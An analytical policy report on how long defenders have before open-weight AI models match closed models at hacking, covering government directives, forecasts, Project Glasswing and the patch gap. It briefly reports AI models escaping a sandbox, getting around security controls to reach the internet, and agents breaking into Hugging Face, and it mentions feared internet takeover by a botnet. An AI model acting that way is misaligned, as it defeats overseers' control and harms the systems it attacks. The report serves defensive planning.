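GLM-5.3 did not quite match Mythos Preview at writing exploits, so the true lag is a little longer. Agencies may also have finished before the deadline, and CISA was responding to more than one model. Still, a faster decision would not have been enough. Even if CISA had issued the directive on the day of Anthropic's announcement, the deadline would have fallen on October 4, 40 days after GLM-5.3's weights came out.

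One episode in one country is weak evidence for how long governments take. It may also make them look faster than they are, since IAPS points out that models had already shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025, and counting from an earlier warning would make the decision time longer. The same briefing cites a British government assessment that AI's hacking abilities double every four months. At that rate, they would quadruple in the eight months between Anthropic's announcement and the agencies' deadline.

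Governments can act much faster when they can instruct a single company. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, the US government used its export-control powers to recall Claude Mythos 5 worldwide three days after Anthropic released it to vetted defenders in June. A government decision three days after GLM-5.3's weights came out would have left every existing copy in place.

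### When testing before a closed release adds time

Trump's June order asks companies to voluntarily give the government about a month's access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

Whether such a test lengthens the warning depends on what the company would have done without it. Suppose a company finishes training a model on day 0 and needs 30 days to prepare the launch, with or without the test. If the test also takes 30 days, testers who start at once have their answer on day 30 and those who wait for the launch have it on day 60, so testing early shortens the detection time by 30 days.

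Suppose the company could have launched on day 0 but holds the model back for the test. The test result arrives on day 30 whether or not the company waits. The delay still keeps the model from customers who might misuse it, but it gives defenders more time against open-weight models only if it also slows open developers. It will slow a developer that needs the released model's outputs for distillation, but not one that is improving its own models independently.

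When holding back a closed model slows the open ones, the length of the delay matters a great deal. In the illustrative budget, the 90 days in the earlier draft would have covered both detection and decision, while 30 days covers detection but leaves no time to decide.

The results also have to reach the people who run the defences, because a test that only a few officials know about does not shorten a hospital's detection time. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CISA, which helps to secure infrastructure such as banks and power plants, had no access to the model, although other agencies were using it. In June, a lack of White House guidance was still complicating agencies' adoption of the model, according to Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026).

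Developers of open-weight models can create a similar interval by opening a hosted service first and publishing the weights later. Moonshot planned an interval of up to 11 days for Kimi K3, enough for the institutes' preliminary test. Z.ai also waited 11 days with GLM-5.3 while it ran safety tests with vetted security partners, but CAISI published its assessment more than three weeks after the weights came out. Even a 30-day interval would have ended four days before CAISI published. For a developer that wants outside results before deciding whether to publish the weights, a fixed waiting period is less useful than an agreement on which tests to finish before publication.

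### What changes when the lag is zero

With L at zero, every triggered defence is late by D + C + P. CISA's directive would have been 244 days late instead of 104. If an open-weight model is the first to have the ability, detection time lasts until somebody happens to test that model for it.

A triggered measure waits for evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, and a standing measure does not. A planner can tell them apart by asking what has to happen before work begins. Backup generators that a hospital installed last year are a standing measure, because they will keep it running after an attack on the power grid whichever model the attackers used and whether or not anyone had tested it. A repair fund that a parliament will vote on after the first alarming test result is a triggered measure, even if the bill is already drafted. Some defences combine the two. If protective equipment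 is stockpiled against an outbreak, as Toner suggests, only its distribution has to wait for an alarm.

Officials can shorten the time a triggered measure takes by doing parts of it in advance. If they agree beforehand on who will sign which order, and the decision takes a day instead of two months, the defence in the illustrative budget arrives about four months after the model at zero lag, instead of six.

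A government can also start work on a defence in response to a forecast, rather than waiting to detect the ability. Under the same time budget, it would need the forecast five months before the ability appears, to allow two months to decide and three to deploy. Such a defence counts as standing, because no test has yet shown the need for it.

With standing defences, somebody has to pay for them in years when no threat arrives and choose them without knowing which dangerous ability will come first. Triggers avoid both problems. When the lag is comfortably longer than D + C + P, waiting for a test result is cheaper and probably better. That argument weakens as the lag shrinks, starting with the defences that take longest to deploy. Some standing measures are easy to justify at any lag, such as the secure funding IAPS recommends for the public databases of known software flaws, which defenders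 would need even if AI stopped improving. An expensive defence against an ability that no model has yet shown is much harder to justify.

The remaining option at zero lag is to delay the capability or its release, for example by limiting the publication of weights or the supply of computing power. A limit on publication has to be in force before the weights come out, so a government that waits until an open model proves dangerous is too late to apply the limit to that model.

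### Why each danger needs its own budget

A planner who uses the lag in general ability to estimate the warning time for hacking can be badly wrong. In April, IAPS used an estimate that Chinese models were about seven months behind in general ability to project that they might match Mythos Preview at hacking by November or sooner. With a seven-month lag, CISA's directive would have been about one month late instead of three and a half. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, the model was five months behind.

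How long it takes to detect a capability depends on how it is tested. A computer can run and score most hacking tests, and the institutes had results for Kimi K3 within a week. Uplift trials in biology take longer because researchers have to recruit people and watch them do laboratory work. NIST's guide to measuring uplift is still a draft, open for comment until February 22, 2027.

Deployment times differ even more. A software company can send out a fix within days, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best. Deployment times also vary among defenders facing the same danger, since CISA can require federal civilian agencies to follow its directive but can only encourage a city's water company to do so.

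The harm from being late also varies. Suppose that, without a defence, successful attacks of some kind would come at random, on average once every 100 months. A defence that is one month late leaves a 1% chance of at least one attack in the meantime, and one that is six months late leaves a chance of almost 6%. For the theft of a company's files, many planners would accept either risk and spend the money on recovery. For the release of a pandemic virus, even a 1% risk is a strong reason to pay for a standing defence.

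## Using closed models to foresee what open models will do

A planner who knows how long a defence takes to deploy still needs to estimate when the dangerous open-weight model will arrive. The usual method is to test the strongest closed model on a fixed set of tasks from one area of danger and record which ones it completes, and how often. Testers then take the date when the closed model first showed the ability and add the measured lag between closed and open-weight models in that area. If a closed model first completed a certain kind of attack on March 1, and open-weight models trail by four to seven months in hacking, the forecast is July 1 to October 1. If a defence takes three months to deploy, work has to start by April 1 for it to be ready by July 1.

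Testers need the closed model's safeguards turned off, because otherwise the test would mostly measure how well the company protects its service. Outsiders can't turn the safeguards off themselves, so they depend on the developer's cooperation.

The method assumes that open developers will stay about as far behind closed developers as they have been. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* supports this assumption, arguing that the closed frontier has been about six months ahead for several years and will probably stay there, which would give closed developers six months to warn everyone else. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that American closed developers will widen their lead, partly because they can train on what users do with their coding tools. It also predicts that Chinese open developers will run short of money, perhaps as soon as late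 2026, and that this will affect their models three to nine months later. If so, forecasts based on past lags will give dates that are too early, which for most defences is less harmful than dates that are too late.

### Checking a forecast from June 2026

On June 24, 2026, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, told a conference that advanced AI hacking abilities could reach open-weight models within seven to ten months, according to Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026). That range runs from January 24 to April 24, 2027. Two months later, on August 25, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. A company that had planned to have its defences ready by late January would have been five months late.

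This verdict depends on what "advanced" meant. Clinton's main example was Mythos Preview. If the word meant models like Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in the month of the speech, the forecast may yet prove right, because GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits.

Part of the error comes from the starting date. Anthropic put the lag at roughly seven to ten months, and Clinton's forecast gave the same figure from the day of the speech, when Mythos Preview was already eleven weeks old. The count should start on April 7, when Anthropic announced that model. Three weeks before Clinton spoke, Andrew Strait of the UK's AISI had given a shorter lag of five to seven months, as Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reported. With the same starting date for everyone, the forecasts compare like this:

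| Source of the lag | Lag | Forecast, counted from April 7 | Release of GLM-5.3's weights on August 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, June | 7 to 10 months | November 7 to February 7 | 74 days before the range |
| Strait, June | 5 to 7 months | September 7 to November 7 | 13 days before the range |
| AISI's tests, July | 4 to 7 months | August 7 to November 7 | 18 days into the range |

The rest of Clinton's error comes from the lag itself. Seven to ten months is close to the six to ten that AISI had measured for models released in most of 2025, and a forecast using that older range would also have been off, by 43 days. So the lag needs to be remeasured with every important open-weight release.

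One hit is weak evidence for the method, especially with a range three months wide.

### GLM-5.3's unplanned gain

GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came entirely from post-training, and Z.ai says in its model card that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-writing tasks, the number solved within six hours rose from 39 to 130. The model's score on Artificial Analysis's general index rose only from 53 to 60, so anyone tracking just general ability would have seen a fairly ordinary update.

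Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so the gain was only partly unplanned. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* adds that the company was not building a dedicated hacking model, and that the skills appeared as it trained the model on longer and more varied software projects. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai needed more practice environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build some of them. If Z.ai could not predict the jump in exploit writing from its own training recipe, outsiders were unlikely to predict it.

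Clinton gave a similar explanation for Mythos Preview. He called its hacking skill an unintended result of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to improve its coding. Two developers on different continents got the same by-product from similar training, so forecasters can watch for open developers that greatly expand this kind of training on coding. Their models will probably get better at hacking too, even if the developers don't intend it. Forecasters can't tell from two cases how large the next jump will be.

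Gains from post-training are harder to foresee than gains from a new base model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 just 59 days after it published the weights of GLM-5.2. Because those weights were public, any group with enough skill and computing power could also have trained GLM-5.2 further on hacking tasks without telling anyone. Testing the published model could not show what it might be able to do after further training.

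A government institute could estimate what a capable attacker could make from public weights by doing the extra training itself. It would train the best open-weight model on the dangerous skill for some weeks and test the result. This would cost far more than running a benchmark, and the institute would have to guard the trained model carefully. But the ordinary method, which adds a lag to a closed model's date, doesn't account for what an attacker could achieve with extra training.

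### When no public closed model leads the way

On CyberGym, the test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 led every closed model then listed, so forecasters had no earlier closed-model result from which to estimate when an open model would reach that score. The same could happen in any area where an open developer makes a special effort. Interconnects predicts that open models will keep up in some areas and fall behind in others, and that investment in open models built for a single field will grow.

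In such an area, the only remedy is to test open-weight models directly, preferably while the developer still offers the model only through its own service. These tests detect capabilities rather than forecast them, so they give no more warning than the time left before the weights are released.

Benchmarks can also overstate what an open-weight model can do. Interconnects finds that closed models have tended to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores. An open-weight model that matches an older closed model on a test may therefore be less reliable in a real attack. This is a reason to record whole attacks and success rates as well as benchmark scores.

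Forecasters also start counting too late when a closed developer keeps its best model private.

### Reporting models before their release

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted on August 18, 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for hacking in the company's safety framework. Adding AISI's lag of four to seven months to that date puts an open-weight model with the same ability between December 18, 2026 and March 18, 2027. This forecast is probably too early, because AISI counts the lag from a closed model's release and Astra had not yet been released.

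Disclosing a closed model's abilities lets defenders start preparing earlier, though it does not change when the open-weight model arrives. The extra warning is the time between the disclosure and the day defenders would otherwise have learned of the abilities. Mythos Preview provides a rough estimate. Defenders who learned of its abilities from Anthropic's announcement in April had 140 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. If Anthropic had said nothing until June 9, when it released Claude Fable 5, the first model of that class for the general public, they would have had 77 days, or 63 fewer.

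*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that could make reports come even earlier. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the law would make companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally. The assessment at internal use is more useful for forecasting, because there is no finished model to test when training starts.

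AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests measuring companies' capabilities on a common index, with some private benchmarks to make cheating harder, and letting third parties test internal models. A general index would be too coarse for a forecast of hacking, as GLM-5.3's seven-point rise showed. A more useful report would give, for each danger:

- the date when the model first showed the ability
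- the tasks it completed with safeguards off, and how often
- how hard the testers tried to bring out its best performance
- when the company expects to release it, and to whom

The recipients need different levels of detail. A testing institute needs the full record to repeat the work. An agency such as CISA needs to know which kinds of systems the model can break into. A hospital needs a list of what to fix and a deadline, and it should get them soon after the agency does. Publishing the full record would help attackers and show rival developers what is possible.

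Companies have reasons to under-report, such as fear of restrictions, and sometimes to exaggerate, since a dangerous model sounds powerful. In his September essay, Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in each company, with access like an employee's, to report incidents and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, who could confirm whether its reports are complete.

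Even good reporting can't give the slowest defences enough time. With the same decision and deployment times, Anthropic would have had to report Mythos Preview's ability on December 24, 2025, which was 104 days before it did, for CISA's deadline to fall on the day GLM-5.3's weights came out. Anthropic may not have had a model to test by then.

### The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic

Forecasts from closed models also depend on closed developers continuing to reach new capabilities first, and the two leading American companies slowed down in the second half of 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it). Lotz dates a delay in training OpenAI's most powerful models to September, after an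 internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. According to 刘, the company said on November 18 that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards.

Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Constantin reports that the company will use the time to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend), and that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse.

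After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). AI Futures Project suggests perhaps nine months.

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for pacing. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He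 thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to be worth studying for these problems, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

He still opposes a complete stop. In the November essay he calls it infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build the technology first and that companies can build it safely.

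### What a slowdown does to the lag

Suppose that closed developers reach a capability d days later than they would have, and that a share s of this delay passes on to open developers. If the lag was L, it becomes

L − (1 − s) × d.

With Raschka's lag of 93 days and a delay of 42 days, the result depends heavily on s:

| Share passed on (s) | New lag | Arrival of the open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
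| 0 | 51 days | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 72 days | 21 days later |
| 1 | 93 days | 42 days later |

The open-weight model does not arrive sooner in any of these cases. A defender whose work doesn't depend on seeing a closed model first, such as a hospital replacing old software, loses nothing from the slowdown and may gain time. The slowdown hurts defences that start only after a closed model has shown the danger, and defenders who had hoped to use that model to repair their systems.

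The value of s is uncertain. *America First* notes a tension between two common claims, that China will overtake the United States if American companies slow down and that Chinese models have advanced by copying American ones. If the copying matters enough, slowing American models alone might slow everyone. Interconnects doubts that distillation is that important and credits the open developers' own talent and computing power. GLM-5.3 also suggests that s is well below 1, since much of its gain came from practice environments that Z.ai and its agents built. It is too early to estimate s from the 2026 delays. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after OpenAI's pauses, but by then it also had newer models from other closed developers to learn from.

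One company's pause may delay the frontier by less than the announcement suggests. If Anthropic leads and waits 42 days while a rival 20 days behind continues, the frontier is delayed by only 20 days. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A larger effect on the lag would require several of them to slow down together.

A lasting slowdown would matter more than a single delay. If closed developers progressed at a fraction r of their former speed and open developers did not slow down, the open models would catch up after L / (1 − r) days. With a lag of 93 days, closed developers would lose their lead after 186 days at half speed, or after 372 days at three-quarters speed. Here too, open developers would slow down as they got closer because they rely on the closed models.

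A slowdown has to cover both groups to keep the lag from shrinking. Amodei's plan therefore includes export controls and an attempt to coordinate with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. But defenders also rely on that lead for warning.

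Unlike a pause in training, a pause in releases leaves the closed developer's real lead intact, because it still has the more capable model, but to outsiders the gap appears to close. Publishing the withheld model's test results would restore most of the warning of what open models will soon do, and Anthropic could do this during its current pause in general releases.

Slower progress in closed models could also make DeepSeek more cautious about releasing weights. The risk policy it briefly posted in December sorts each new model by comparing it with the best existing models in each area of risk. A model that beats other open-weight models but trails the closed frontier goes into the middle tier. One that reaches the frontier goes into the top tier, and 刘 reports that DeepSeek would then publish the weights only if its assessment showed an ample margin of safety. If the closed frontier did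 not advance for a few months, a model otherwise bound for the middle tier could end up in the top one.

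## Securing software before open models can attack it

Companies' clearest attempt to use the lag between closed and open-weight models has been to defend against hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, 140 days before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3.

Securing software this way takes seven steps. The developer of a closed model gives defenders early access to it, and they use it to search programs for flaws. Someone confirms that each flaw is real and not already known. A programmer who understands the code writes a fix and checks that it breaks nothing else, and the software's maker ships the fix in an update. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the update. Some users never will, and defenders won't find every flaw, so the last step is to limit what an attacker can do after getting in.

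AI has made finding software flaws fast and cheap. The other steps in securing software still depend mostly on people, and a flaw can be attacked until the user installs the update. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how much security has improved.

### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic called its programme Project Glasswing. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and the foundation itself. In all, about 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for its models and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

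In the first month or so, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. One partner bank used the model to stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic reasonably withholds the details so that attackers can't use them before users have the fixes. But Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the refusal "a big problem" and noted that almost none of the flaws had a fix. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public figures omit the repairs that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own products. Those figures cover only open-source software, where progress is probably slower.

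On June 2, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3's weights came out 84 days later. Dedicated help for defenders of industrial equipment came even later. In October, about six weeks after GLM-5.3's release, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that Anthropic was bringing Claude to them through 11 firms.

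Starting with the large software companies made sense because a fix in Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it, including water companies. But the operators who need the most time to install fixes got the least warning.

OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into two tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), posted on August 10. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models with fewer blocks on security work, for tasks such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for authorised attack testing. OpenAI verifies users' identities and monitors what they do. Since September, it has also required individuals to log in with hardware security keys.

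The tiers exist because safeguards also obstruct defenders. On OpenAI's own set of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% even with Blue access. According to Aspen Digital, closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests in July while it was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents, so it turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2.

With GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, three critical ones in a database and at least five in a mobile operating system. When it published those numbers, it was still working with others to disclose and fix the flaws. On September 3 it also committed $1 billion, first for American organisations with limited security resources. The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* explains that the money is for subsidised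 access rather than grants, and that OpenAI wants the organisations to use it within six months.

### How Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in a month

The best-documented success is Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

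Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks down the 423 bugs by how they were found. Mozilla found 271 with Mythos Preview and fixed them all in a single release. Outsiders reported 41. Mozilla found the other 111, about a third each with Mythos Preview, other AI models and older methods. Mozilla's own use of AI therefore accounts for about 345 of the 423 bugs, or about four-fifths.

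Not all of these bugs were dangerous. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, and it gives that rating without checking whether an attack would work. An attacker usually needs to combine several such bugs to take over the browser.

More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla built most of the process before it had Mythos Preview, starting with Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could use. The process picks which parts of the code to search, makes the model prove each bug with a test that triggers it, removes duplicates, and tracks each bug until the fix ships. Once this was running, Mozilla found it trivial to swap in a better model. Other software makers can build the same process with public models, without waiting for an invitation or a warning.

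In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla argues that making bugs easier to find favours defenders in the long run. An attacker could always spend months hunting for one bug that the defenders had missed, but that advantage shrinks when defenders can easily find the same bugs. Mozilla also says it has seen no bug from the model that an elite human researcher could not have found, which suggests that the supply of bugs is finite. The argument is persuasive for Firefox, which has paid engineers and updates itself on users' computers, but much of the software that other programs depend on has no paid engineers.

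### The backlog in open-source software

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers, known as maintainers, look after many of them. By May 22 the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 deserved the serious rating. (Aspen Digital gives 1,587 as the number of serious flaws, but the checkers had downgraded almost a third of those.)

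At that point Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most of the reports were less than 90 days old, the usual time allowed before a flaw's details become public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Many were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, but that average can only include flaws that maintainers had already fixed.

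Later counts cover flaws of every severity, so the fair comparison is with the all-severity figures for May 22 in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the current version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
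| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Maintainers fixed 532 flaws in those 164 days, while Anthropic reported another 3,491. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take almost four years even if no more reports arrived. This estimate is probably too high, since some reports are duplicates or false alarms and Anthropic doesn't hear about every fix. But roughly 28,000 more candidates had yet to be reviewed or reported.

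The security company VulnCheck was more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. KIberblick compared VulnCheck's count with Anthropic's figures and found the criticism partly justified and partly based on a misreading. The total of 629 fixes is probably closer to the truth, because Anthropic withholds many details from the ledger until the disclosure period ends. Even so, about seven in eight reported flaws had no known fix.

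VulnCheck also found that the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Late bookkeeping may explain some of that increase. But as VulnCheck had warned, the longer a flaw goes unaddressed, the more likely someone else is to find it. If other researchers keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar models probably can too.

Anthropic attributes the delay to a shortage of people to check what the models find. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it offered maintainers free scans by its strongest models. Maintainers who join get the reports sooner because no human checks them first, but they have to do the checking themselves. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports when VulnCheck looked. They rejected 19 as not security flaws and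 rated the other six as low severity.

That result appears to conflict with the 94.2% of findings that outside firms had judged valid, partly because the firms count any real security bug, including ones that a maintainer would decline to fix. The share worth fixing matters more to a volunteer with little free time.

Organisations that repair their own code move much faster than open-source projects. Anthropic says business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It also says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). AI can also help write the fixes, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for this. So open-source projects are probably slow more because they have too few reviewers than because the fixes are hard.

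From January 2027, Anthropic plans to wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing the details of serious flaws. A shorter period makes sense if attackers can find the same flaws anyway, but it will put more pressure on maintainers who already have a long queue.

### Why the patch gap decides the outcome

The patch gap is the time between a security fix becoming public and users installing it. Anyone can compare the old program with the new one and see what changed, so during the gap attackers know roughly where the flaw is while most users are still running the flawed version.

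Experts used to need weeks to turn a published fix into an attack. WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. A 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant included 25 flaws that were exploited after a fix was released. Attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much AI shortens this time. They gave Anthropic's models 18 published fixes for the part of Firefox that runs programs on web pages. Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of them, the first in under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Half of the fixes had been public for at least 19 days before a release delivered them to users.

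The team then tested Mythos Preview on 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The model turned 8 of them into complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer, at an average cost of about $2,000. Claude Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, produced two of the Firefox exploits and none of the Windows ones, even with its safeguards off.

These attacks were not complete break-ins. The Firefox tests used one component outside the full browser, and the Windows attacks require the attacker to already have limited access to the machine. Xiao and colleagues add that attackers still have to find victims, deliver the attack and avoid detection. But writing the exploit was the step that most needed rare expertise.

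In June, only a closed model with restricted access could reliably build exploits from public security fixes. By the end of October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), written for Epoch AI, had shown that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could do similar work. The model compromised all six Firefox versions tested, which were released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 in computing each. An attacker could read files on a user's computer once the user visited a web page. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and no provider's safeguards intervened.

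This attack went further than Anthropic's Firefox test because it worked against the whole browser. The team spent more than $100,000 in total, including the cost of building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions relied partly on a separate, unpublished flaw that Mozilla fixed on October 27, after the team reported it. The team spent about another $100,000 on Google's Chrome, but GLM-5.3 failed against it. Ament and colleagues don't find the Chrome result very reassuring, since an attack might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model.

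Suppose that a user installs a fix p days after it becomes public and that attackers need a days to build an exploit from it. The user is then exposed for p − a days, or not at all if a is larger:

| Time until the fix is installed | Exposed if an exploit takes 30 days | Exposed if it takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0 days | 9 days |
| 19 days | 0 days | 17 days |
| 43 days | 13 days | 41 days |
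| 365 days | 335 days | 363 days |

Microsoft's managed update service forces a restart at 11 days, and the median wait in the Firefox study is 19 days. For flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers already use, the median time to fully resolve one is 43 days, up from 32 according to Aspen Digital. The last row represents a machine that gets one service a year.

Faster exploits most affect people who update within a few weeks, because they used to be safe and no longer are. A machine serviced once a year was already exposed for most of the year, but many more people can now afford to attack it. According to jyn in *a year to fix security*, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 runs on hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000, though jyn had no hacking scores for it.

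The patch gap also means that finding flaws can put some users at greater risk. When Glasswing's partners publish a fix for an old flaw, it protects users who install it but leaves everyone else easier to attack than before, unless attackers already knew about the flaw. Finding thousands of flaws therefore helps only to the extent that users install the fixes. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them sooner. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but if attackers can build an exploit in less than two days, they still have most of the week to use it.

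Recorded attacks are much rarer than these tests might suggest. VulnCheck knows of attackers using two of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding, and it concludes that the danger is overstated. This is useful evidence against panic, but it covers only a small share of the year's published flaws, and most of the period it describes came before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

### The companies' letter of August 2026

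On August 27, two days after GLM-5.3's weights came out, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). OODA Loop's *‘We have a limited window’* counted 116 signatories.

*A call for collective action on cyber defense*, a letter published by OpenAI, asks every organisation to treat its defences with the urgency of a major incident. It asks governments to pay to protect essential services that lack staff or money, and AI companies to provide access to models, funding and hands-on help. It also suggests measuring progress by how many organisations are protected and how quickly defenders contain attacks. These would be much better measures than the number of flaws found.

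The letter sets no deadlines and commits nobody to a particular sum. Many of the signatories also sell the AI models and security products they recommend. Still, the advice is close to what people without a commercial interest were asking for. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the Washington think tank CSIS urged Congress to fund repairs for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities.

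### Equipment that nobody can update in days

A browser can download a fix in the background and needs only a restart, but hospital scanners, water pumps and factory controllers often run around the clock, and their operators can change the software only during planned maintenance. Sometimes only the manufacturer can supply new software. jyn adds that critical systems may need a technician on site, or a gradual rollout so that one bad update does not stop everything. Fixing Linux also doesn't protect a power company that still runs Windows Server 2012.

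Early access to a closed model helps these operators less than it helps Mozilla. Mozilla can fix the flaws it finds, but a hospital that finds a flaw in a scanner has to wait for the manufacturer to release a patch, and then for a day when patients don't need the machine. The letter's signatories accept that some systems can't be patched without disrupting essential services, and recommend "compensating controls" for them. For example, a hospital might block every connection to the scanner except the one from the computer that stores its images.

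The other obstacle is a lack of money and staff. jyn thinks hospitals and local governments are the least likely to get funding elsewhere, and criticises Trump's June order as unfunded and voluntary. Aspen Digital finds that the American government has prioritised restricting models over helping critical infrastructure. In July the government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to coordinate reports of flaws, but didn't explain how it would check and prioritise fixes or help operators who can't afford to apply them.

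### What still helps at zero lag

When open-weight models reach the frontier with no lag, nobody gets early access, so attackers and defenders start searching for flaws on the same day. Defensive measures still work if they don't depend on knowing which flaw an attacker will use, or if they make every later repair faster.

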